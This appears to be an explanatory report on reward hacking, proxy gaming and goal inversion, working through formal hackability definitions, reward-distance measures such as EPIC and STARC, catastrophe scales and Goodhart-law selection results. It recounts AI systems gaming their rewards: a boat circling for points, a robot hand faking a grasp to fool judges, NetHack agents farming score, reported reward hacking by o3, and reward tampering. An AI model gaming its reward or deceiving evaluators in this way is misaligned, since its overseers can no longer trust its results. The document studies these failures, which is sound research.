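# Reward hacking, proxy gaming and goal inversion: when optimisation produces the opposite of what was intended

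## What are reward hacking, proxy gaming and goal inversion?

Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system trained to earn a high score learns to earn it in a way that does not give its designers what they wanted. Proxy gaming is the broader term for raising a measure by means that do not serve its purpose, whether a person, an institution or a machine does so. Goal inversion is rarer, and occurs when a goal ranks outcomes in roughly the reverse of the order the designers want. People easily confuse reward hacking with goal inversion because both can end badly and both begin with an attempt to tell a machine what to aim for. But a score with a loophole may still rank nearly all outcomes correctly, whereas reversing the sign of even a perfectly accurate score makes it rank all of them backwards.

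### How a reward trains a system

Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many trials, training makes the rewarded actions more likely, until the policy is something like "on below 70, off above".

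The return is the total reward over a run. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The policy or its surroundings can be random, so training aims to maximise the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. Because J(π) is a single number, a reward function ranks all possible policies from worst to best. Much of the theory of reward hacking compares two such rankings.

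Few rewards come as close as the thermostat's to stating everything their designer wants. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it, and the proxy is the measure that training optimises in its place. Some true objectives, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation, are too hard to specify. Others are easy to recognise but achieved too rarely to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Agents win so seldom that they learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed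 monsters over and over.

With chatbots, the proxy is often a trained network. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the usual method, as Lambert describes it, the model estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The scores can therefore show which answer is better but not whether either is good.

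Reinforcement learning then treats the language model as the policy, the prompt as the state, the whole answer as the action, and the reward model's score as the reward. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For InstructGPT, whose training method became the standard one, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

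Left to itself this procedure can go wrong in odd ways, because a reward model may happen to give high scores to strange text, such as a rare word repeated many times. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and training maximises

expected score − β × (divergence of the current model from the starting model).

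The penalty is large when the new model often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model, which leaves less freedom to raise the score. Most implementations still used such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The penalty limits how far the optimisation goes but does not correct the score. With enough training, the reward model's score usually keeps climbing while the quality of the answers rises, peaks and then declines. That decline is a strong Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. In the weak form, further optimisation of the proxy merely stops helping.

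### The boat that never finished

People gamed proxies long before machines did. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers and learns none of the material. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) describes universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

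The best-known case in a trained system is the boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained it on CoastRunners, a game that most people would understand as a race to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

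The learning algorithm worked properly and found a very good policy for the reward it had. A worse algorithm might have missed the lagoon and followed the course. Krakovna and colleagues point out that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner can find intricate loopholes that a weak one cannot. Whether a reward function fails in this way also depends on the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon.

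Replacing the score with a human judge does not remove the problem. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip showed it closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand had not taken hold of anything.

Researchers use these terms differently. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, and distinguish flawed rewards from environments whose bugs let an agent bypass the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a study of language models that run code and edit files, uses "reward hacking" only for exploits that target a reward or measurement mechanism. It also cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of such behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In this report, reward hacking means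 proxy gaming by a trained system whose proxy is its reward. It includes reward tampering, where the system interferes with the process that produces the reward, for instance by taking over the computer that stores the reward and setting it to a high value.

### When is a proxy hackable?

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take a true reward with expected return J_true, a proxy with expected return J_proxy, and a set of policies that the agent might follow. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

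J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward function and a true reward function form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values these rooms, when clean, at 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively, but tells the robot only to clean rooms, so the proxy counts each clean room as 1.

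| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3 | 5.5 |

The proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner values the kitchen more, at 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the same proxy would be unhackable, at least for a robot that cleans each room fully or not at all. Leaving rooms out of the instructions can also be safe or unsafe. If the owner values all three rooms equally and asks only for the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's values. If the owner asks only for the attic, the robot will rank a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can omit details as long as all the omitted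 details together matter less than any single one it includes.

This safety can disappear when the robot chooses its actions at random with set probabilities, as most trained policies do. In the example where the kitchen is worth 2, a policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Another policy always cleans the attic and, one day in ten, the bedroom as well, which gives an average proxy return of 1.1 and an average true return of 1.15. The second policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return, so the pair of rewards that looked safe is now hackable.

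Almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies (strictly, all those that depend only on the current state), a pair is unhackable only if one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. To calculate a policy's expected return, we multiply the reward for each state and action by how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, discounting later visits, and add up the results. If neither reward is trivial and the two rank policies differently, their sums increase in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Such a change is always available to a policy that gives every action some probability. The result still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning those within any fixed margin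 of the best.

A second, more encouraging theorem states that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this theorem, which fails in the degenerate case where the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line. Neither theorem offers much reassurance to someone training a large network, because the network's possible policies are too numerous to form a short list.

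### Why hackability does not pick out the dangerous cases

If nearly every useful proxy is hackable, we cannot use the label to separate harmful proxies from harmless ones. Giving the cleaning robot a reward of 1 for each room it cleans is a hackable proxy, yet the policy that maximises it cleans the whole house, which is what the owner wants most. The proxy causes trouble only if something stops the robot from finishing, such as a battery that lasts for two small rooms or one large one. A complete reversal of the owner's true values, with a minus sign in front of each, is also hackable by the same definition, but the policy that maximises that reward cleans nothing.

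Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, whether or not training would ever move from one to the other. The definition also treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, even though the risks are asymmetric. A dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, but no one needs to worry that training it to wash dishes will pass through that policy.

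Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, raise a different objection. They think it odd to call optimising the negated true reward "reward hacking", even though it makes the true reward fall, because the negated reward was never a good proxy. Their definition starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving before optimisation, such as typical human driving or the behaviour of a language model before reinforcement learning. A measure counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward under that policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in normal traffic. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

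This definition seems clearly better for the present purpose. It excludes a reversed objective from the start, and it replaces "some policy is worse" with "the result is worse than what we had". But whether something counts as reward hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. The CoastRunners agent did terribly compared with human players, who mostly try to finish, but lost little or nothing compared with a boat steered at random, which would hardly ever finish either. This report uses the term more broadly, so it counts the agent as reward hacking in both comparisons and treats falling below a baseline as a separate matter.

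### Three things that can be reversed

That separate matter is outcome reversal, in which optimisation leaves things worse, by the true objective, than if no one had optimised anything. It depends on what happened in the world, whatever the system was optimising for. Suppose a hospital wants its sickest patients treated and rewards a scheduling system for short waiting lists. The system shortens the lists by removing the sickest patients, so fewer of them get treatment than before. The outcome has reversed even though the specified objective is not the opposite of the true one, since short lists and treated patients usually go together.

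The second possibility is that the specified objective, the reward or loss that training optimises, is reversed. If a programmer at the hospital enters "sick patients treated" with a minus sign, training rewards the system for leaving them untreated. The system can then do harm without having to find a loophole.

A reversal can also arise in the learned goal, which is whatever the trained system has come to pursue. In this version the hospital's reward is correct, but when the trained system is used in a ward unlike those in its training, it works to keep the sickest patients waiting longest.

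"Goal inversion" can mean that the objective is reversed or that the learned goal is reversed, and any claim about it needs to specify which. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for misaligned systems in general. In goal misspecification, developers or users give the system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. For example, a game-playing agent learned to go to the place where a coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Its learned goal was closer to an orthogonal objective, which is unrelated to the true objective, than to a reversed one. Wrong goals will often be of this kind.

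A reversed objective does not always produce a reversed outcome. The cleaning robot with the minus sign has a reversed objective, but it can only clean or refrain from cleaning, so the worst it can do is leave the house as dirty as it would have been without a robot. If it also had a bucket of mud, it could make the house dirtier, which would reverse the outcome too. Similarly, a reversed learned goal may do no damage while the system lacks the means or opportunity to act on it. A system can also do real harm without a reversed goal, as the waiting-list system does.

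Each case needs different evidence. For the outcome, someone has to measure the true objective, or a good stand-in for it, and compare the result with a stated baseline. Engineers can examine a specified objective directly, by reading the code or by giving a reward model pairs of answers in which one is indisputably better. The learned goal is much harder to establish, because two systems with different goals can behave identically throughout training if those goals never call for different actions there. An investigator has to find situations in which they do, as researchers did by moving the coin, and even then a single surprising choice may be a mistake rather than evidence of a goal.

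## How can a missed target be told apart from a reversed one?

A missed target and a reversed one can look much the same at first, since in both cases the system does well by its own measure and the designers are unhappy. To help tell them apart, researchers can calculate how far the specified objective points away from the true one, expressed as a distance between reward functions. They can also compare the outcome with reference points, such as what would have happened with no system at all. Both measurements are needed because a nearly correct objective can lead to disaster, while a fully reversed one may do only minor harm, such as leaving a house dirty.

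### The distance between two objectives

Subtracting one reward function from another does not show whether a target was missed or reversed, because the size of the difference does not reflect how the two functions rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers enormously but leaves the ranking the same. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for each clean room are almost equal, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

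Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It removes irrelevant differences between reward functions before comparing them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues developed a family of distances that remove more of these differences in *STARC* (2023), short for standardised reward comparison. The standardisation has three parts.

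- **Shaping.** Designers often add bonuses to help an agent learn, such as 5 points for entering the kitchen. If the agent loses the same 5 points on leaving, the bonus cancels out. In general, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run this changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so no policy gains on another. Both EPIC and STARC remove it.
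- **Chance.** If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is worth the same on average as 2 in one and 0 in the other. STARC treats such rewards as equal. EPIC does not, because its designers wanted a measure that works without knowing how the environment behaves.
- **Scale.** Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes no rankings, so both methods ignore it. Multiplying by a negative number reverses every ranking, so they keep the sign.

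STARC's standardising step removes exactly those changes to a reward that leave its ranking of policies the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

After standardising, each reward is an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and only its direction matters. In the most common version of STARC, the distance between two rewards is half the length of the straight line between the tips of their arrows. If the angle between the arrows is θ, that comes to

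d = sin(θ/2).

EPIC defines the distance between two rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the standardised rewards over a sample of possible moves. This is the same formula with ρ in place of cos θ. Both distances are 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

Unrelated rewards are at 90 degrees to each other. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe approximately orthogonal rewards as having a distance of about 0.5, but their own formula gives sin 45°, or about 0.71. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or to a comparison with a trivial reward, which has no direction. The easiest fix is to use the angle itself, which the STARC definition also permits. Dividing it by 180 degrees puts orthogonal rewards at exactly 0.5.

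If the difference between two policies is equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that the two rewards rank those policies in opposite orders is θ/180, where θ is the angle between the rewards in degrees. For orthogonal rewards, this probability is one half.

Training an agent and watching what it does can miss differences between rewards that a direct comparison would detect. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent looks perfect as long as A is available, but if A becomes unreachable, it chooses C, which the user likes least. In one of their small grid environments, two rewards led to the same best route when the agent always moved where it intended. When it could slip, one reward made it worth taking a lower-reward route to avoid a cliff and the other did not. The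 EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, which corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

### The cleaning robot in degrees

We can apply this to the cleaning robot from Skalse and colleagues, whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 1.5 and 3 while the proxy counts each as 1. The return is just the sum over the rooms cleaned, so we can compare the two lists of values directly. The cosine of the angle is the sum of the products divided by the product of the lengths:

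cos θ = (1 × 1 + 1.5 × 1 + 3 × 1) / (3.5 × 1.73) ≈ 0.907,

which makes the angle about 25 degrees. For comparison, take a robot with the values 3, 0 and −1. The products are 3, 0 and −3, which add up to zero, so this list is exactly orthogonal to the owner's. The negated list is at 180 degrees.

The eight possible sets of clean rooms form 28 pairs. The table gives the share of those pairs on which the robot and the owner disagree, counting a tie as half a disagreement.

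| Robot's values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Angle | sin(θ/2) | Pairs in dispute | Rooms the robot cleans | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 25° | 0.22 | 14% | All three | 5.5 |
| 3, 0, −1 | 90° | 0.71 | 57% | Attic, perhaps bedroom | 1 or 2.5 |
| −1, −1.5, −3 | 180° | 1 | 100% | None | 0 |

The return falls as the angle grows, but none of the three robots leaves the house worse than it would have been without a robot. Even the robot with unrelated values does some good, because it happens to value clean attics and cannot make a kitchen dirtier.

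The angle between a proxy and the true reward also doesn't show whether the proxy is hackable. The safe proxy that left out one of three equally valued rooms is 35 degrees from the true reward, further than the hackable one at 25 degrees. This can happen because a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whereas the angle depends on all the pairs.

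### Why a random objective is almost never a reversed one

Skalse and Abate note that almost all reward functions are close to orthogonal to any given one. This is true when the space of rewards has many dimensions. With only three rooms, about one in 21 randomly chosen directions would fall within 25 degrees of the owner's values, and just as many within 25 degrees of their opposite. But the number of dimensions for a standardised reward is the number of states times one less than the number of actions, so even a toy environment with 32 states and 4 actions has 96. There, about 95 per cent of random directions lie between 78 and 102 degrees from the owner's values. With a million dimensions, 95 per cent lie within roughly a tenth of a degree of 90.

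A goal that came out of training more or less at random would almost certainly be unrelated to what people want. It would be no more likely to be the reverse of the true objective than to be the true objective itself. An exactly reversed objective must contain as much information about human preferences as a correct one, and that information must have a source.

This geometry is reassuring only about rewards chosen at random. Designers try to write down the right reward, and a single misplaced minus sign then turns a nearly correct reward into a nearly opposite one. Most possible objectives are not reversed, but we can't infer from this how often real mistakes reverse one.

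A change of environment can also reverse an agent's behaviour, even if nobody changes the reward. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid and two rewards that are equivalent on a slippery floor and opposite on a firm one. To get this result, suppose that a step to the right on the slippery floor goes straight one time in three and slides diagonally the other two. The first reward gives 1 for any movement to the right. The second gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for going diagonally right, which also averages 1. For movements to the left, the signs are reversed. Watching agents on the slippery floor would not reveal which reward each was trained on. On the firm floor, where every step goes straight, an agent trained on the first reward goes right and an agent trained on the second goes left.

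### How far to trust a small distance

The main argument for STARC is that it limits regret, which is the true return lost by following the wrong reward. If policy π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ on the proxy, then

J_true(π₁) − J_true(π₂) ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form: some pair of policies always exists for which the loss is at least another constant times the same range times d. Up to these constants, then, a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

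Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.856 for a typical STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC. Larger environments are harder because the distance can only be estimated from samples. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, the estimated distance from the correct reward was 0.45 for a shaped copy of it, 0.63 for a version with a second, decoy target, 0.69 for a random reward and 0.85 for the negated reward, on a scale where reversal is 1. The order is right, but the shaped copy should have been at 0, because it ranks every policy correctly. Someone who had only the number 0.45 would think it a rather poor proxy.

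The opposite error, in which a bad reward measures as close to the correct one, is more dangerous. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat measures like theirs. Their agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal, and Mirage matched the correct reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Random exploration seldom reached that spot, so the distance on data from random exploration was only 0.017. On data from an expert, who went straight to the goal, it was 0.00005. Yet an agent trained on Mirage ended with a return of −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the correct reward. A reward learned from preference comparisons had a larger distance on the random data, 0.069, but the agent trained on it did almost as well as the best, with a return of −5.6. Mirage's distance was large, at 0.40, only on data that mixed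 expert and random behaviour.

The lesson carries over to any check on a reward model that uses ordinary answers. Training will look for extraordinary ones.

Even an exact angle can mislead when the agent can do one thing many times. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions a designer who notices that a robot normally cleans better the more bleach it uses. Suppose the designer gets the three room values exactly right and adds a reward of 0.1 for each bucket of bleach, when the true reward for each bucket is −0.2. The lists (1, 1.5, 3, 0.1) and (1, 1.5, 3, −0.2) are only 5 degrees apart, compared with 25 degrees for the robot that simply counted rooms. If there are 100 buckets in the cupboard, the robot will clean the house and pour out all of them, for a proxy return of 15.5 and a true return of −14.5. The angle includes bleach as one of four items and doesn't reflect how often the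 robot can pour it. The regret bound still holds, but only because U is large in a house with that much bleach. Whether an error like this outweighs the correct values depends on how large it can grow at the extremes.

### Four reference points for outcomes

The owner of the bleached house would be better off without the robot, and no measure of distance between objectives can show that. The STARC bound measures loss as a share of the range from the best policy to the worst, so the same figure could apply to a slightly disappointing robot or a ruinous one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a better scale for this, using four values, each an expected true return.

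**Best-case value** is what an agent would achieve if it knew the environment and the designer's preferences and followed the best possible policy.

**Baseline value** is the value of the outcome if nobody deployed the agent and people carried on without it. Any outcome with a lower value is harmful, so the baseline is the natural dividing line for outcome reversal.

**Orthogonal value** is the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it is the expected return of a sequence of states that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible distribution (the one the shortest computer program can describe).

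**Worst-case value** is the return an agent would get if it knew as much as the best-case agent and used that knowledge to make it as low as possible.

Marklund and colleagues' main example is the building game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city and considers bringing in an AI to help. The baseline is the city as it will be if the player continues alone. For the orthogonal value, they imagine a world of a billion cells that either has a random one of 440 kinds of block in each cell or contains only air. A Python program for the random world needs only 12 characters beyond the standard opening and closing. That is far too few to describe a park or a handsome building, so the city is lost, but it is also too few to describe anything the player would hate. For the worst case, they imagine a player with a phobia of spiders and a city in which every structure looks like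 a giant spider.

They then define how catastrophic an outcome is. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than if the agent had been absent. At η = 1, the agent has wiped out all the benefit of what people built and would have gone on to build. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only at a tiny η. This scale improves on definitions with a single baseline, including the one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which put breaking a vase and destroying a city in the same category.

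In a small grid example, the reward is highest near one cell and lowest near another, and the designer does not know where either is. People have already moved things towards the good cell, and without an agent they would continue to do so. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement. No sequence of states could be worth more than 10. The orthogonal value is 0, because a position chosen without regard to the two cells is as likely to be near one as the other. An agent that lowered the value to 3.9, halfway between the baseline and orthogonal values, would therefore be half-catastrophic.

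Marklund and colleagues think theories of misalignment should generally not use the worst case as their reference point, because the usual worry is about an agent that causes a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing a goal that is misspecified or unrelated to human preferences. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest. The animals suffer terribly, but less than they would if people set out to torture them, so deliberate torture is the wrong reference point for judging logging.

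This seems right for most of the subject, and it fits the geometry, since unrelated goals vastly outnumber reversed ones. The exception is an agent with a reversed goal, which aims at the worst case. A study of goal inversion therefore has to include the value of the worst case, but it should not assume that every badly misaligned system is heading towards that outcome.

### Where the different failures fall

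*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives two simple examples of reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess may close its eyes, which leaves the room as it was and the outcome at the baseline. A robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes may make more of them. If it leaves some behind or breaks things, the outcome is below the baseline, though probably closer to the broken vase than to the ruined city. The bleach robot shows that a hack can push the outcome much lower when the agent can repeat it without limit.

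A powerful AI in the Minecraft world whose only objective is to collect as much stone as possible will take the city's buildings apart for their stone, and the outcome will be near the orthogonal value. If its objective were instead to collect something found only in a distant corner of the map, it might never come near the city, and the outcome would be close to the baseline. An orthogonal objective therefore need not produce the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues originally defined that value as what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, but they gave up the definition because it depended on such facts about the environment. An agent pressing buttons at random would hardly change anything and would finish slightly below the baseline.

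An inverted optimiser builds the spiders. It is the only one of these systems that would try to go below the orthogonal value, because that takes detailed knowledge of what the player hates and a reason to act on it. It also needs the ability to act, since a cleaning robot with negated values but no mud leaves the room in the same state as the robot with its eyes closed.

For this reason, the severity of an outcome is poor evidence of whether the objective was reversed. The scale also has practical limits. An investigator can often estimate the baseline, for instance from similar places that did not use the system, but has to imagine the orthogonal and worst-case values. Measuring the distance between objectives requires a true reward to compare with, which rarely exists outside benchmarks.

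The most useful substitute is to give the system, or its reward model, many pairs of options where informed people agree which is better. A sound proxy should match their choices most of the time, an unrelated objective about half the time, and a reversed one hardly ever. Systematic disagreement is therefore more informative than random disagreement, and it can be checked further by flipping the ranking, which should produce a good ranking only if the original was reversed. The pairs must include unusual options, or a reward like Mirage will pass the test.

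| Case | Agreement with informed people on pairs | Outcome | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless hack | Well above half, except near the loophole | About the baseline | The score rises while the task stays undone |
| Harmful hack | Well above half, except near the loophole | Below the baseline, sometimes far below | The damage comes from whatever earns reward, and stops when the reward for it does |
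| Indifferent powerful optimiser | About half | From near the baseline to near the orthogonal value | It damages what it can use or what is in its way, and ignores the rest |
| Inverted optimiser | Close to none | Below the orthogonal value if it is capable enough; near the baseline if it can do little | It does most damage to what people value most, even when that earns it nothing else |

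## When does optimising an imperfect measure do worse than not optimising at all?

Optimising a flawed measure usually helps at first. Whether it keeps helping depends on how large the measure's rare, extreme errors are and on which options they favour. Very large errors can cancel all the benefit of optimisation. They make the result worse than choosing at random only if they tend to favour bad options over good ones.

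### Keeping the top of a list

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a very simple version of the problem. Take a large pool of options, such as research proposals or trained networks, and give each a true value G and a measured value

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is the error. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M, and optimising harder means keeping a smaller fraction α of the pool. In most of their results the error is independent of the goal, so a good option and a bad one have the same chance of any given error. If ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal over the whole pool is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

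When G and ξ both follow normal distributions, the measure stays useful even under very strict selection. An option that measures m points above average has a true value that is, on average, ρ²m points above average. At a correlation ρ of 0.9, 81 per cent of any lead is real on average, so stricter selection always gives a better expected result. The correlation among the selected options does fall towards zero as selection gets stricter, because their measured values bunch together just above the threshold while their true values still vary, but it falls extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough condition for the measure to remain informative among the top options is α > exp(−1/(2ε²)). At a correlation of 0.99, that allows selecting as few as one option in 50 billion.

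Power-law errors behave very differently. Their probability density is proportional to x^−β, so at β = 3.5 an error twice as large is only about six times rarer, and a large pool will contain some huge ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine such errors with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, which means that no option can be truly outstanding. Once the threshold m is high enough, the options that pass it with true value g have an average measured value of

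E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

Among options that pass, the average score falls as g rises. With m = 2 and β = 3.5, the perfect options that pass average 2.67 and the worthless ones average 3.33. A worthless option needs an error of at least 2 to pass, while a perfect one needs only 1. Under a power law, the average amount by which the error exceeds this minimum is proportional to the minimum itself. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worst of the options that pass, and stricter selection makes the result worse. Exponential errors are the borderline case. Their average excess is the same whatever the minimum, so beyond some point the correlation between score and quality is zero and stricter selection no longer affects quality.

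The table works out the power-law case for β = 3.5 and a correlation of 0.9 over the whole pool.

| Share of the pool kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.51 |

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb of keeping at least a fraction ε of the candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99, the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule looks too strict for the example in the table, where the decline starts at around 10 per cent. Still, most people would consider a correlation of 0.9 with what they wanted very good, and would use such a measure to pick one candidate out of a thousand.

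The distribution of the goal matters too. If true values also follow a power law, with a fatter tail than the errors, the extreme scores come mostly from options with extreme true values, and the correlation between score and true value at the top approaches 1. If the errors have the fatter tail, stronger selection eventually lowers the true value of the options selected, but this can happen very late. In one of the paper's examples, the decline begins only when selection keeps about one option in four million.

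### Why independent errors stop at the average

The average true value in the table never drops below 0.50, which is what a random pick would give. Independent errors of any distribution can't push the average below that of a random pick, because an option with true value g passes the threshold with probability P(ξ ≥ m − g), which never falls as g rises. Selection therefore either favours better options or, in the limit, doesn't distinguish between them, in which case optimising may achieve nothing.

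How reassuring it is to fall back to the average depends on the options being averaged. A hospital that replaces a good treatment with a random one from the literature has made things worse, even though the replacement is average. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar point about a superintelligent robot that maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. Most of the outcomes the robot could bring about are far worse than the world people already have, so an average one would be a catastrophe.

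### Errors that favour the worst options

Selection can push the result below the pool's average only if the measure's errors depend on the true value, g. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst-case theorem shows that a slight dependence is enough. In their construction, every true value is zero or negative, and the errors have the same variance and an average of zero at each true value. Checking the average and spread of the errors at every level of quality would therefore reveal nothing wrong. Only the tail of the error distribution varies, following a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − g). The exponent is 5 for the best options, at g = 0, and 4.1 for options at g = −9. A lower exponent means a fatter tail, so worse options are more likely to have enormous errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

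Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, link goal and error more directly. Their goal is exponentially distributed with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and for an option with true value g, the chance of an error above x is

exp(−g((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how quickly large errors become rare. When g is near zero this chance stays high even for large x, so the highest scores go almost entirely to nearly worthless options. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the selected options is about (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 1, b = 3 and a threshold of 30, it is about 0.001, against 1 for a random pick. Oddly, a lighter tail makes things worse here. At b = 4 the average is about 0.00004, because an error of that size is then even stronger evidence that the option is bad.

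The bleach robot from the previous section had dependent errors of this kind. Each bucket raised its proxy return and lowered its true return, so the policies with the largest errors were also the worst. The same dependence arises whenever the easiest way to inflate a measure does damage that grows with the inflation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possibilities into four classes.

| Class | As selection on the measure tightens | Example |
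|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The correlation stays positive and the goal approaches its maximum | Power-law goal with a fatter tail than the errors |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and normal errors |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal with independent power-law errors |
| Strong | The goal approaches its minimum | Errors with the best chance of being huge where the goal is lowest |

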